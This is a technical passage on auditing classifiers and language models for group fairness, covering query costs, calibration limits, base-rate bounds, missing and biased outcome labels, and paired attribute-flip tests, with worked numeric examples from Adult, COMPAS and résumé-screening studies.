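The table shows the results for an auditor who sees only decisions. The larger model is a neural network with two hidden layers, and the smaller one has a single hidden layer and was trained much less.

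| Data and model | Criterion | True gap | Mean queries | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, larger | Demographic parity | 0.172 | 191 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Adult, smaller | Demographic parity | 0.171 | 215 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| California, larger | Demographic parity | 0.092 | 2,349 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| California, smaller | Demographic parity | 0.089 | 2,412 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
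| Adult, larger | Equal opportunity | 0.075 | 2,751 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Adult, smaller | Equal opportunity | 0.082 | 2,492 | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| California, larger | Equal opportunity | 0.020 | 2,711 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| California, smaller | Equal opportunity | 0.009 | 1,257 | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Testing equal opportunity is harder partly because it uses only people with Y = 1. In the Adult data this left 3,362 high earners, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues note that the balance between men and women can also be less favourable in this smaller pool. The difficulty also depends on how far the gaps exceed the tolerance, which on Adult was 12 points for selection rates but only about 3 for true positive rates. The number of queries needed grows roughly with the inverse square of this excess, so an excess of 3 points takes about 16 times as many queries as one of 12. The California gaps in selection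 rates are a fairer comparison because they exceeded the tolerance by about 4 points, and the test detected them in 70% to 75% of runs.

The query counts also exclude the work of obtaining labels, because the researchers selected the high earners before the audit began. If one person in four were a high earner, an auditor starting without labels would have to check the incomes of about four people for each useful query.

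A simpler test that used all the available queries gave the correct result on equal opportunity in every Adult run. This was inevitable because it queried all 3,362 high earners, the same people the researchers had used to calculate the true gap. This success does not show that 3,362 cases would be enough for a reliable conclusion about a wider population.

The researchers also trained models to satisfy demographic parity. One, trained on the Adult data, had a selection gap of only 0.004 but an equal opportunity gap of 0.32. To see how this can happen, suppose 300 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women are high earners, and a model selects 150 people of each sex. If all the selected men and 85 of the selected women are high earners, the true positive rates are 50% for men and 85% for women. An auditor without outcome data would see only the equal selection rates.

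### When scores replace decisions

Pitsiorlas and colleagues repeated the audits with access to scores, and then to logits. The logit of a score s is log[s/(1 − s)], which spreads out scores close to 0 and 1. For demographic parity, logits cut the average number of queries from about 2,350 to 710 for the larger California model, and from 191 to 77 for the larger Adult model. For equal opportunity on Adult, neither scores nor logits consistently helped. On the California data, using scores reduced the number of queries, but the audits with logits were often inconclusive.

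These tests compared the groups' average scores or logits, which are only proxies for the gap in decisions. If everyone in group a scored 0.51 and everyone in group b 0.49, the averages would differ by 0.02, but a cut-off of 0.5 would select all of group a and none of group b. The tests also needed separate tolerances for scores and logits, since a gap of five percentage points in selection rates does not correspond to a fixed difference in either.

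Comparing average scores among people with Y = 1 directly tests one criterion from the impossibility theorems, Kleinberg and colleagues' balance for the positive class. An auditor who has the scores and knows the cut-off can also recover the decisions and run the original test.

### Choosing queries to a language model

*Audit Me If You Can* introduces BAFA, a method for choosing queries to a language model instead of sampling them at random. BAFA estimates the gap between groups in AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If a moderation model scores toxic comments higher than harmless ones 90% of the time for comments about men and 80% of the time for comments about women, the AUC gap is 0.10.

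BAFA starts with a small, balanced set of queries and trains two smaller language models to reproduce the audited model's answers to within a set margin. Within that margin, one model makes the AUC gap as large as possible and the other as small as possible, and the two gaps form an interval. BAFA then queries the audited model on the texts where the two models disagree most, adds the answers to the training data and retrains both. It stops when half the width of the interval is at most the error the auditor will accept, and reports the midpoint.

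The first experiment used about 50,000 online comments and a toxicity classifier with a deliberately created gap of about 0.14. BAFA reached an average error of 0.02 after 144 queries, while sampling balanced by group and label needed 5,956. The second experiment used biographies and GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, and BAFA needed 340 queries compared with 1,748 for balanced sampling. When an error of 0.05 was acceptable, BAFA's advantage on the biographies shrank to 148 queries compared with 212. But the true gap there was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so a guess of zero, made without any queries, would also have been within 0.05.

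The savings at the stricter setting are large, but BAFA's interval is reliable only if the smaller models can imitate the target well enough and the training finds the extreme cases. BAFA also does not reduce the cost of labelling the pool.

An AUC gap also doesn't measure a difference in error rates. If every score in group b were 0.2 lower, the group's AUC would stay the same because the order of its scores would not change. But fewer of the group's toxic comments would reach the cut-off, so its false negative rate would rise.

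### Predictive parity and calibration

An auditor can test predictive parity with only decisions and true outcomes, by comparing the share of flagged cases in each group that are truly positive. Testing calibration also requires scores. A lender's approval looks the same whether the score was 0.6 or 0.9, so an auditor who sees only approvals cannot check whether 60% of applicants who scored 0.6 and 90% of those who scored 0.9 would repay.

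Unlike the error-rate test, both tests need a pool with realistic base rates. Suppose a face matcher finds 90% of true matches and wrongly matches 1% of pairs showing different people. If half the pairs in the pool are true matches, 99% of the matches it reports are correct, but if only one pair in 100 is a true match, 48% are correct. The auditor would have to use a pool with the same base rate as in real use or reweight the results.

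Suppose an auditor tests the calibration of a moderation model whose score is supposed to be the probability that raters will call a comment toxic. The auditor has 1,000 labelled comments about each group and sorts them into three bins by score.

| Score bin | Group a: comments | Group a: mean score | Group a: toxic | Group b: comments | Group b: mean score | Group b: toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
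| Low | 500 | 0.10 | 10% | 500 | 0.12 | 10% |
| Middle | 300 | 0.50 | 52% | 300 | 0.50 | 40% |
| High | 200 | 0.85 | 83% | 200 | 0.85 | 70% |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the differences between mean score and outcome rate, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

group a: 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.01

group b: 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07

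In the high bin for group b, the 95% interval for the toxic share runs from about 64% to 76%. The mean score of 85% is at least nine points higher, so the auditor can refute calibration at a five-point tolerance. The auditor cannot confirm calibration for group a, even though the observed differences there are small, because the toxic share in the middle bin, for example, could be almost eight points above the mean score.

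The expected calibration error cannot be negative, so chance differences push it above zero. A perfectly calibrated model with group a's scores would have an error of about 0.016 on average in a sample this size, so group a's error of 0.01 is not evidence of miscalibration.

Wide bins can also hide errors. If half the comments in the middle bin scored 0.4 and were toxic 60% of the time, while the other half scored 0.6 and were toxic 40% of the time, the average score and the overall toxicity rate would both be 50%, so the bin would look calibrated. Narrower bins would reveal the errors, but each needs its own sample. With ten equally wide bins and a margin of error of five percentage points in each, auditing a calibrated model requires about 2,600 labelled cases per group, if the auditor can find exactly as many as each bin needs. Random sampling requires more because some scores are rare.

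Some scores are not meant as probabilities. NIST says that face-recognition similarity scores cannot be read as probabilities of a match, and that developers use different scales, such as 0 to 1 or 300 to 10,000. An auditor could still test Chouldechova's weaker condition, that a given score corresponds to the same outcome rate in each group.

IBM's gender classifier returned a confidence score between 0 and 1. Buolamwini and Gebru found scores from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women, but only 65% of the labels for these women were correct, which suggests the system was overconfident about them.

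### Calibration when errors are rare

A more accurate model can make calibration harder to check, because the auditor sees fewer mistakes. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proves limits on how precisely anyone can estimate a model's expected calibration error. Here the score is the model's confidence in its own answer, and the outcome is whether that answer is correct. With m randomly chosen labelled cases and an error rate ε, the smallest error that an estimator can guarantee is roughly

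(Lε/m)^(1/3)

L limits how quickly the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. The formula omits constants and logarithmic factors and describes the worst case for models whose confidence is mostly close to their overall accuracy.

With L = 1 and an error rate of 15%, the limit is about 8 percentage points for 250 labelled cases and 2 points for 14,000. The limit shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes eight times as many, compared with four times as many to halve the margin on a selection rate.

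This limit falls as the error rate falls, but more slowly. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, an auditor needs on the order of 10,000 labels to estimate its miscalibration to within one percentage point. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, estimating its miscalibration to within 0.1 points takes about a million. Detecting miscalibration as large as the error rate, ε, is easier. It takes about 1/ε labels, or 1,000 in the second case, because with far fewer the auditor would probably not see any mistakes.

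Auditors can get more accurate estimates by choosing the confidence levels at which they collect labels. Wang proves that the limit then becomes roughly √(ε/m), whatever the value of L. With 10,000 labels, an error rate of 16% and L = 1, the limit falls from about 2.5 points to 0.4. In experiments with three language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, estimates made this way were off by 0.8 to 0.9 points with 2,000 labels.

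If the auditor samples from the whole population, testing a group that makes up 5% of it takes 20 times as many labels as are needed from the group itself. For an example with ten groups, an error rate of 5% and a precision of two percentage points, Wang calculates a total of 1.25 million labels. This seems ten times too high, because the calculation counts a separate population sample for each group. One sample of 125,000 would include about 6,250 people from each 5% group, which is the number the formula requires.

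An auditor cannot, in general, estimate calibration without labels. Suppose a model gives every answer with 80% confidence. It might be right 80% of the time, with no calibration error, or 40% of the time, with an error of 40 points. The questions, answers and confidence levels could be identical in both cases, so any method that uses only these will give the same estimate for both and be wrong by at least 20 points in one. Wang shows that the same limit applies when a second language model judges the answers without access to the correct ones.

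## What can be tested when outcomes are missing or mismeasured

Most outside auditors don't know the true outcomes for the people they ask about. A nonprofit that submits 10,000 loan profiles gets back 10,000 decisions, but it cannot look up who would have repaid. Wang's argument that nobody can estimate calibration without labels then extends to error rates and predictive parity.

### One set of answers, three sets of outcomes

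Suppose the nonprofit has queried the lender from the first example about 1,000 applicants in each group. It knows every input, score and decision, including that the lender approved 600 people in group a and 300 in group b. The table shows three sets of outcomes that are consistent with this information.

| | Original example | Balanced errors | Equal base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, group a (approved) | 600 (480) | 800 (560) | 500 (400) |
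| Would repay, group b (approved) | 400 (240) | 200 (140) | 500 (250) |
| True positive rate, a / b | 80% / 60% | 70% / 70% | 80% / 50% |
| False positive rate, a / b | 30% / 10% | 20% / 20% | 40% / 10% |
| Share of correct approvals, a / b | 80% / 80% | 93% / 47% | 67% / 83% |

The lender meets predictive parity in the first column, error-rate balance in the second, and neither in the third. Its scores are calibrated only in the first. In the third column the base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorems do not rule out meeting every criterion. Without outcomes, the auditor can't tell whether the conflict between the criteria applies to this lender.

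More queries to the model would not make up for missing repayment outcomes. Queries show how the model treats each kind of applicant, and a good sample shows how common each kind is in each group. But the chance that each kind of applicant would repay depends on the applicants, so the model's answers are consistent with any value between 0 and 1.

### Checks that need only base rates

An outsider can sometimes learn each group's base rate without seeing any individual's outcome. *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics* (Sabato and Yom-Tov, 2026) describes a hypothetical health insurer that publishes how many people it classifies as at risk of diabetes in each American state. Government agencies publish how common diabetes is in each state. These figures are not enough to determine the insurer's error rates, but they rule out some combinations of them.

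Under error-rate balance, the gap in selection rates is (p_a − p_b)(TPR − FPR), as the earlier proof showed. Because TPR − FPR is at most 1, a model with balanced error rates cannot have a selection gap larger than the base-rate gap. The lender in the original example has a selection gap of 30 points and a base-rate gap of 20, so an auditor who knows the selection rates and base rates can rule out error-rate balance.

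The same numbers show how large the violation must be. When error rates differ, the selection gap is

r_a − r_b = (p_a − p_b)(TPR_b − FPR_b) + p_a(TPR_a − TPR_b) + (1 − p_a)(FPR_a − FPR_b)

where r is a group's selection rate. The last two terms together are a weighted average of the differences in error rates. Any excess of the selection gap over the base-rate gap has to come from them, so at least one error rate must differ by at least that excess. For the lender, the excess is 10 points, and both error rates actually differ by 20.

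This check would have worked on COMPAS. In ProPublica's counts, the tool flagged about 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants, a gap of 24 points, while the groups' rearrest rates were 12 points apart. Reporters who could only query the tool could therefore have refuted error-rate balance and shown that one of the error rates differed between the groups by at least 12 points. They would have needed realistic answers for a sample of real defendants from each group and each group's rearrest rate in the county.

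Solving for both error rates catches some cases that the simple comparison misses. Sabato and Yom-Tov trained a model to predict high earners in the Adult data. The base rates were 30.0% for men and 10.9% for women, and the model selected 27.2% of men and 8.5% of women. The selection gap of 18.8 points is slightly smaller than the base-rate gap of 19.1, so the model passes the simple check. But if both sexes had the same error rates, these selection rates would require a false positive rate of about −2%, which is impossible. The error rates therefore can't be equal, but they could be within five points of each other. For example, true positive rates of 82% for men and 78% for women, with false positive rates of 4% and 0%, would fit.

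A lender can pass the check and still have unequal error rates. Suppose another lender has the same base rates, 60% and 40%, and approves 50% of group a and 40% of group b, with 1,000 applicants in each group. Its error rates could be equal, with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. But it could also be approving 500 future repayers and no defaulters in group a, and 100 future repayers and 300 defaulters in group b, which would make the true positive rates 83% and 25%.

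An auditor who can see scores can check calibration in a similar way, because calibrated scores have a mean equal to the base rate in each group. The first lender's scores average 0.6 in group a. If reliable figures showed that 70% of the group would repay, the scores would be 10 points too low on average, which would refute calibration at a five-point tolerance. Only about 400 queries are needed to estimate the mean score to within 2.5 points. But a matching mean is weak evidence of calibration. A lender could score half of group b at 0.8 and the other half at 0, for an average of 0.4. If nobody in the first half would repay and 80% of the second half would, the mean would match the base rate of 40% even though the scores rank people backwards.

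COMPAS's ten-point scores are not probabilities, so their mean can't be compared with a base rate. Chouldechova's weaker condition, equal outcome rates at each score, still has a testable consequence. Let m(s) be the shared outcome rate at score s, and let q_a(s) and q_b(s) be the shares of each group with that score. Then

p_a − p_b = Σ m(s) · [q_a(s) − q_b(s)]

Because m(s) lies between 0 and 1, the base-rate gap cannot exceed the sum of the positive brackets. This condition would fail if two groups had identical score distributions but different base rates. The first lender meets it, since its positive brackets add to 40 points and its base-rate gap is 20.

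All of these checks require base rates for the same population that the auditor queried. This is realistic for diabetes or income, which governments measure in surveys, but much less so for loans. Default statistics usually cover only people who got a loan, but the auditor needs the share of all applicants who would repay.

### How little the base rates reveal about one group

To find the possible error rates for a single group, let t be the share of the group that is both positive and selected. It cannot exceed the selection rate r or the base rate p. It also cannot be less than r + p − 1, because if 80% of people are selected and 70% are positive, at least 50% must be both. Dividing by p gives the bounds on the true positive rate:

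max(0, r + p − 1)/p ≤ TPR ≤ min(r, p)/p

In a group of 100 people with 51 positives and 50 selections (p = 0.51, r = 0.50), between 1 and 50 people could be both positive and selected. The true positive rate could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 98%, and the false positive rate anywhere from 0% to 100%.

For COMPAS, these bounds put the true positive rate between 20% and 100% for Black defendants and between 0% and 88% for white defendants. The actual rates were 72% and 52%. The ranges overlap so much that an auditor could not refute equal opportunity, even though the same four percentages are enough to refute error-rate balance.

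The bounds become useful when selection rates are far from base rates. If a lender approves 90% of a group in which 60% would repay, it must approve at least 83% of the repayers. If it approves only 20% of another group in which 40% would repay, it can approve at most half of the repayers. The two groups' true positive rates then differ by at least 33 points. An auditor can also bound the share of approved applicants who would repay, by dividing the bounds on the number of approved repayers by the number of approved applicants instead of the number of repayers. Predictive parity fails if the two groups' ranges for this share do not overlap.

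### Using many groups

More groups make the test of error-rate balance stronger. If every group had the same error rates, each group's selection rate would be

r = FPR + p(TPR − FPR)

so plotting selection rates against base rates would put every group on one straight line. A line always passes through two points, which is why two groups can refute balance only when the line implies an error rate below 0% or above 100%. A third group provides a real test.

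An example from Sabato and Yom-Tov has two equally large regions. In one, 30% of people are positive and the model flags 50%. In the other, 70% are positive and the model flags 70%. If the model has the same error rates in both regions, its true positive rate must be 85% and its false positive rate 35%, so it is wrong about 25% of people. The lowest overall error possible with these figures is 10%, but the error rates would then differ between regions. A provider therefore cannot truthfully claim both equal error rates and 90% accuracy. If there were a third region where half the people are positive, equal error rates would require the model to flag 60% of people there, and any other figure would disprove the claim that the rates are equal.

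Real figures rarely fall exactly on a line, so Sabato and Yom-Tov measure the smallest share of the population that the model could be treating differently from a common baseline. Suppose the baseline wrongly flags 10% of negatives, but the model wrongly flags 20% of one group's negatives. About 11% of that group's negatives then count as treated differently, because flagging 11% automatically and the rest at the baseline rate would produce a rate of 20%. Sabato and Yom-Tov need only selection rates, base rates and group sizes to calculate the lowest value this measure could have.

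They tested the method on more than 800 models trained on 1990 US census data, grouping people by the state where they worked. The lower bound was typically 48% of the true value for linear models and 23% for decision trees. With only two groups, it could be much weaker. For a model trained on the COMPAS data, the bound was 3.3% and the true value was 10.4%. For the Adult model above, the bound was 0.5% and the true value was 5.1%. A low bound is therefore not evidence that error rates are equal, although a high one is good evidence that they are unequal.

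In another application, Sabato and Yom-Tov classified Bing users as having cancer if they wrote queries such as "I have" followed by the name of the disease. They compared each state's share of such users with official cancer statistics. Relative to the number of cases, the model had to treat at least 12% of people differently for breast cancer and 35% for stomach cancer. These figures assume that Bing's users in each state resemble the state's residents, and differences between the two groups could account for some of the apparent unfairness. *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification* (Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov, 2022) extends the approach to models that choose between more than two labels.

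### When the lender knows only who it approved

A lender's own records have selective labels, meaning that they include repayment outcomes only for the applicants it approved. In the original example, 480 of the 600 people approved in group a repaid, as did 240 of the 300 in group b. The lender can use these figures to test predictive parity at its own cut-off, because that criterion concerns only approved applicants. It can also check calibration for scores above the cut-off.

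The lender cannot do the same for equal opportunity. Its repayment records include only people it approved, so the true positive rate in those records is 100% for both groups, however it treated the people it refused. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the equal-opportunity gap among accepted people is always zero, so an auditor who calculated it from these records in the ordinary way would find perfect fairness.

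If the auditor makes no assumptions about the refused applicants, anywhere from none to all of them might have repaid. The true positive rate is then between 55% and 100% in group a and between 26% and 100% in group b. But if the auditor also knows the base rates among all applicants, they can calculate the exact rates from the repayment records. Group a has 600 repayers, and the lender approved 480 of them, so the true positive rate is 80%. The same calculation gives 60% for group b, and the auditor can also calculate the false positive rates from these data.

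*Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback* (Das, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to design audits that pay to obtain the missing outcomes. The auditor asks the lender to approve some people it would have refused and waits to see whether they repay. Each request costs a small amount for collecting the applicant's details, plus a larger amount if the applicant defaults. The method samples each group separately, so it does not pay for more outcomes once it has enough for a group. Das and colleagues prove that no method can do much better without assumptions about the data. In experiments on Adult and law-school data, their methods cost about 50% less than simple alternatives.

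The cost is still considerable. Suppose a much larger lender has the same rates as the one in the example. An auditor could estimate the share of refused applicants who would repay to within 5 percentage points in each group if the lender made loans to about 320 of them in group a and 270 in group b. About 435 of these 590 borrowers would default. The auditor could then place the gap in true positive rates between about 12 and 28 points, which would show that the lender violates equal opportunity. Das and colleagues count the lender's loss, but defaulting would also harm the borrowers. An outsider could not run this audit without the lender's help.

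Das and colleagues also describe a cheaper method that works when the auditor knows the general shape of the data, for instance that the inputs of repayers and defaulters follow two normal distributions that are far enough apart. The auditor learns these distributions mostly from past approvals, buys a few outcomes to get rough base rates, and then estimates the rest from refused applicants' inputs. The number of defaults the auditor pays for no longer grows as the audit becomes more precise. The savings depend on the assumed shape being right for people the lender has always refused.

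Lenders more often fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, a practice the credit industry calls reject inference. The version in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) assumes that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded data would repay equally often. This can fail if a loan officer noticed something that isn't in the records. A strict cut-off creates a different problem. Nobody who scored 0.4 ever got a loan, so the lender has no records of how such people repay, and the prediction has to extrapolate from applicants with higher scores.

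Valdrighi and colleagues derive how errors in these predictions distort the measured gap. For equal opportunity, the result amounts to

measured TPR = true TPR × (true base rate / base rate after filling in predictions)

In group b, 160 of the 700 refused applicants would repay. If a model predicts that only 60 would, the group's base rate appears to be 30% instead of 40%, and its true positive rate appears to be 240/300, or 80%, the same as group a's. An error of 14 percentage points in the predicted repayment rate of group b's refused applicants therefore hides a 20-point gap in true positive rates.

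Because a lender can't see whether the people it refuses would have repaid, Valdrighi and colleagues estimate the prediction error from people it accepted under its current or earlier policies, giving more weight to those who resemble the people it now refuses. This works only if the lender has sometimes accepted such people, so their algorithm encourages it to do so. In partly simulated settings, the results were about as fair as those of an algorithm that could see every outcome. The method was designed for a lender training its own policy, and an outside auditor would have to trust the lender's account of its past policies.

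Missing outcomes don't always prevent an auditor from testing whether a better algorithm exists. This matters in American employment law, for example, which can prohibit a practice if an alternative would serve the employer equally well with less discriminatory impact. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) test whether an existing yes-or-no algorithm could be one of the best available trade-offs between accuracy, measured by the share of wrong decisions, and fairness, measured by the gap in selection rates. Their test assumes nothing about why outcomes are missing. If the algorithm could not be one of the best, they construct an alternative that makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the selection gap, whatever the missing outcomes are.

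An auditor could show that a better algorithm exists without knowing the error rates of the current one. The result is mathematical, and Liu and colleagues are still preparing to apply it to real data. If they also assume that outcomes are missing at random, given the recorded data, and that every kind of person has some chance of a recorded outcome, they can recover the whole set of best trade-offs exactly. A lender with a strict cut-off would not meet the second assumption.

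### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Even a complete set of outcomes may measure the wrong thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a health-care algorithm that predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

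Suppose that in each of two groups, half the patients with a certain score go on to have high costs, so the score is calibrated for costs. If the health system spends heavily on 90% of the seriously ill patients with this score in group a, on 60% of those in group b, and on nobody else, then 56% of the patients with this score are seriously ill in group a and 83% in group b. An auditor who tested calibration using the cost records would find the score calibrated and miss this difference in illness.

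COMPAS has a similar problem, because arrest records miss some offences. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) reproduces earlier bounds by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues on how much this could matter. The bounds assume that everyone with a recorded new offence did reoffend. If, for example, 200 of the 1,488 white defendants without a new arrest in ProPublica's data had also reoffended, they would be 8% of all white defendants in the data. The error rates would depend on how COMPAS had scored these 200 people.

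| Scores of the 200 hidden offenders | False positive rate | False negative rate | Share of correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden offenders | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| All flagged | 12% | 40% | 83% |
| None flagged | 27% | 57% | 59% |
| Flagged as often as arrested offenders | 19% | 48% | 71% |

If COMPAS had flagged all 200, and every Black defendant who reoffended had been arrested, 83% of flags for white defendants would be correct, compared with 63% for Black defendants. The rough predictive parity that Northpointe relied on would disappear.

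The last row shows a case in which an auditor could test equal opportunity using arrests alone. Fawkes and colleagues prove that if, within each group, offenders with high and low scores are equally likely to escape arrest, the false negative rate for arrests equals the false negative rate for offences. COMPAS would then flag arrested offenders as often as those who escaped arrest. This holds even if the police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in the other. The false positive rate and the share of correct flags would still be wrong if calculated from arrests. The assumption is doubtful for COMPAS, because the police may watch people with long records more closely, and such people also tend to score higher.

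A measured gap can shrink while the true gap grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) examines models that outline objects in images, scoring them by how well their outlines overlap with the labelled ones. On a dataset of faces, raising the level of deliberate label corruption from 50% to 75% reduced the measured gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0%. Measured against clean labels, which a real auditor would not have, the gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

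Biased labels also affect the model when the provider trains on them. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which mislabelling positive cases from a disadvantaged group as negative in the training data lowered that group's true positive rate and harmed fairness much more than leaving out members of the group. If the auditor tests the model on labels with the same bias, the auditor may miss the harm. In a lending simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), forcing a model to meet fairness criteria based on biased repayment labels did not remove the true disparities. Demographic parity did remove them, but only because of the simple way the simulation introduced the bias.

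Random label errors can also distort an audit. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) flipped test labels at random while leaving the model unchanged. Flipping 10% of the labels in an income-prediction task changed the measured calibration error by at least 20% of its original value. The effect was larger for the smallest group in every dataset.

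### How much error an audit can withstand

Fawkes and colleagues checked 14 standard fairness datasets for three such problems: outcomes that stand in for something else, missing people or outcomes, and an organisation's own policies affecting the outcome. For example, a bank that charges one group higher interest may cause more defaults in that group. The bank would then have created the difference in base rates that the impossibility theorems assume, and could cite it to justify refusing more of the group's applicants. Every dataset had at least one of the three problems, and about 60% had all of them.

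One method calculates how large the true gap between groups could be if a given share of the data were wrong or missing. It searches through every possible pattern of errors that fits the observed data and the auditor's assumptions, and reports the smallest and largest gaps it finds. One test used a model trained on the Adult data to satisfy error-rate balance. With up to 5% of outcomes wrong and 5% of the population unmeasured, the upper bound on the error-rate gap reached its maximum possible value, so the audit could not have ruled out a gap of any size.

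In this worst case, every error falls where it does the most damage. Errors scattered at random would do much less harm. The worst case is possible because a group's error rates can depend on few people. In the version of the Adult data that Sabato and Yom-Tov used, women who earned more than $50,000 made up 3.6% of the population. In an audit comparing men and women, changing 5% of all labels would be more than enough to change the recorded outcome of every one of these women.

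Demographic parity was the most robust criterion across the 14 datasets, since mismeasured outcomes cannot affect it. Gaps in a single error rate were less robust, and error-rate balance was even less robust because Fawkes and colleagues measured it by the larger of the two error-rate gaps. Predictive parity was the least robust. This ranking is a reason to trust measurements of demographic parity more, but it doesn't make demographic parity the right criterion for a particular decision.

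An auditor who suspects mistakes in the labels can run this kind of analysis in reverse and calculate how many mistakes it would take to change the verdict. Suppose a moderation model misses 300 of 1,000 toxic comments about group a and 200 of 1,000 about group b. For the true miss rates to be equal, raters must have labeled at least 125 harmless comments about group a as toxic, and the model must have missed all 125. If a careful second reading of the 300 missed comments finds only 20 that are harmless, the gap is still about nine percentage points.

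## Changing one attribute in paired queries

An auditor can avoid the problems with outcome data by testing only whether the model's output changes when the protected attribute changes and everything else stays the same. The auditor submits two profiles that differ only in that attribute, or in a signal of it such as a name, and compares the outputs. This comparison doesn't require knowing whether either applicant would repay.

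### What a pair of queries measures

The method comes from tests of human decision-makers. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) describes how enforcers of American fair housing law have long used pairs of testers who have similar backgrounds and needs but differ in a trait such as race, to see whether an agent recommends the same homes to both. The best-known example in hiring is a 2004 correspondence test, in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the gap at about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%.

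Paired queries are easier to run on models than on people. Cen and Alur point out in *AI Auditing and the Access Question* that a firm's recruiters would have to set aside time to judge the auditor's applications, and might behave differently because they knew about the audit. A model can judge thousands of pairs cheaply.

The auditor doesn't need a causal graph either. In real records, men and women also differ in income, occupation and much else, so an analyst has to decide which differences to adjust for. In a paired query, the auditor wrote both profiles and knows that nothing else differs. For a profile x and a model f, the test measures

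f(x, a) − f(x, b)

This is the model's response to that input for that profile. It leaves out any effect that sex had on the applicant's income or career before they applied.

When the output is a yes or no, the auditor counts the pairs that receive different answers. Suppose that in n pairs, the model approves only the group a version n_a times and only the group b version n_b times. Then

average gap = (n_a − n_b)/n

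flip rate = (n_a + n_b)/n

A model can have a high flip rate and almost no average gap. Gao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini 24,024 pairs of résumés with White- and Black-sounding names. The model accepted only the White-named résumé in 871 pairs and only the Black-named one in 904. The decision flipped in 7.4% of the pairs, but the average gap was only 0.1 percentage points because the flips in each direction nearly cancelled out.

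Pairing also requires fewer queries, because most differences between applicants cancel out. If the decision changes in 5% of pairs and the average gap is small, about 1,900 pairs, or 3,800 queries, give a margin of error of one percentage point on the gap. Comparing selection rates in two separate samples could take 38,400 queries for the same margin.

If a model always gives the same answer to the same query, a single pair with different answers proves that the model responds to the attribute. Even if every tested pair gets matching answers, the model might still use the attribute for profiles the auditor didn't test, such as those of applicants under 25.

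### A lender that never reads the sex field

Suppose that a lender's model ignores sex but refuses everyone who has ever taken more than three months of parental leave, and that 5% of men and 70% of women have done so.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refused because of long parental leave | 50 | 700 |
| Approved | 950 | 300 |
| Decisions that change when the auditor flips the sex field | 0 | 0 |

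The model passes all 2,000 flips, yet it approves 95% of men and 30% of women.

The auditor could flip the parental leave field instead, and every decision would change. This would show that the model uses parental leave, but not how many men and women have taken it. The auditor would also have to suspect that field beforehand. A model can combine occupation, postcode and spending habits to predict sex well, even if none of them is a close proxy alone. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a fintech company's loan prices, concludes that algorithms that appear neutral can create consequential racial and gender disparities.

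A model can also fail the paired test but pass the selection-rate test. If the lender ignored parental leave for women only, it would approve all 1,000 women and 950 men, which meets demographic parity at a five-point tolerance. But flipping the sex field would change the decision for all 750 people who had taken long leave. Setting a different cut-off for each group, which Chouldechova suggested as a way to equalise error rates, causes the same kind of failure.

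### Treating similar people similarly

Individual fairness extends the comparison to people who are similar but not identical. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) defines it with two distances:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d measures how different two people are for the task, M(x) gives the probability of each outcome for person x, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose everyone agrees that a $2,000 difference in income counts as a distance of 0.02. If two applicants differ only in this way but have approval chances of 70% and 60%, that pair alone shows that M violates individual fairness. The attribute flip is the special case in which d is zero for people who differ only in sex.

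The definition uses probabilities because almost any useful rule that gives fixed yes-or-no decisions would fail to treat similar people similarly. Under a cut-off of 0.5, for example, applicants who score 0.499 and 0.501 always get opposite decisions, however similar they are. If the model randomises its decisions and the auditor sees only those decisions, it can take about 770 queries per person to estimate the difference between two people's approval chances to within five percentage points.

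A refutation depends on agreement about the similarity measure d, because a lender could otherwise reply that the two applicants were not similar. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, suggest that a regulator could specify the measure, or that it could come from existing scores, such as credit scores.

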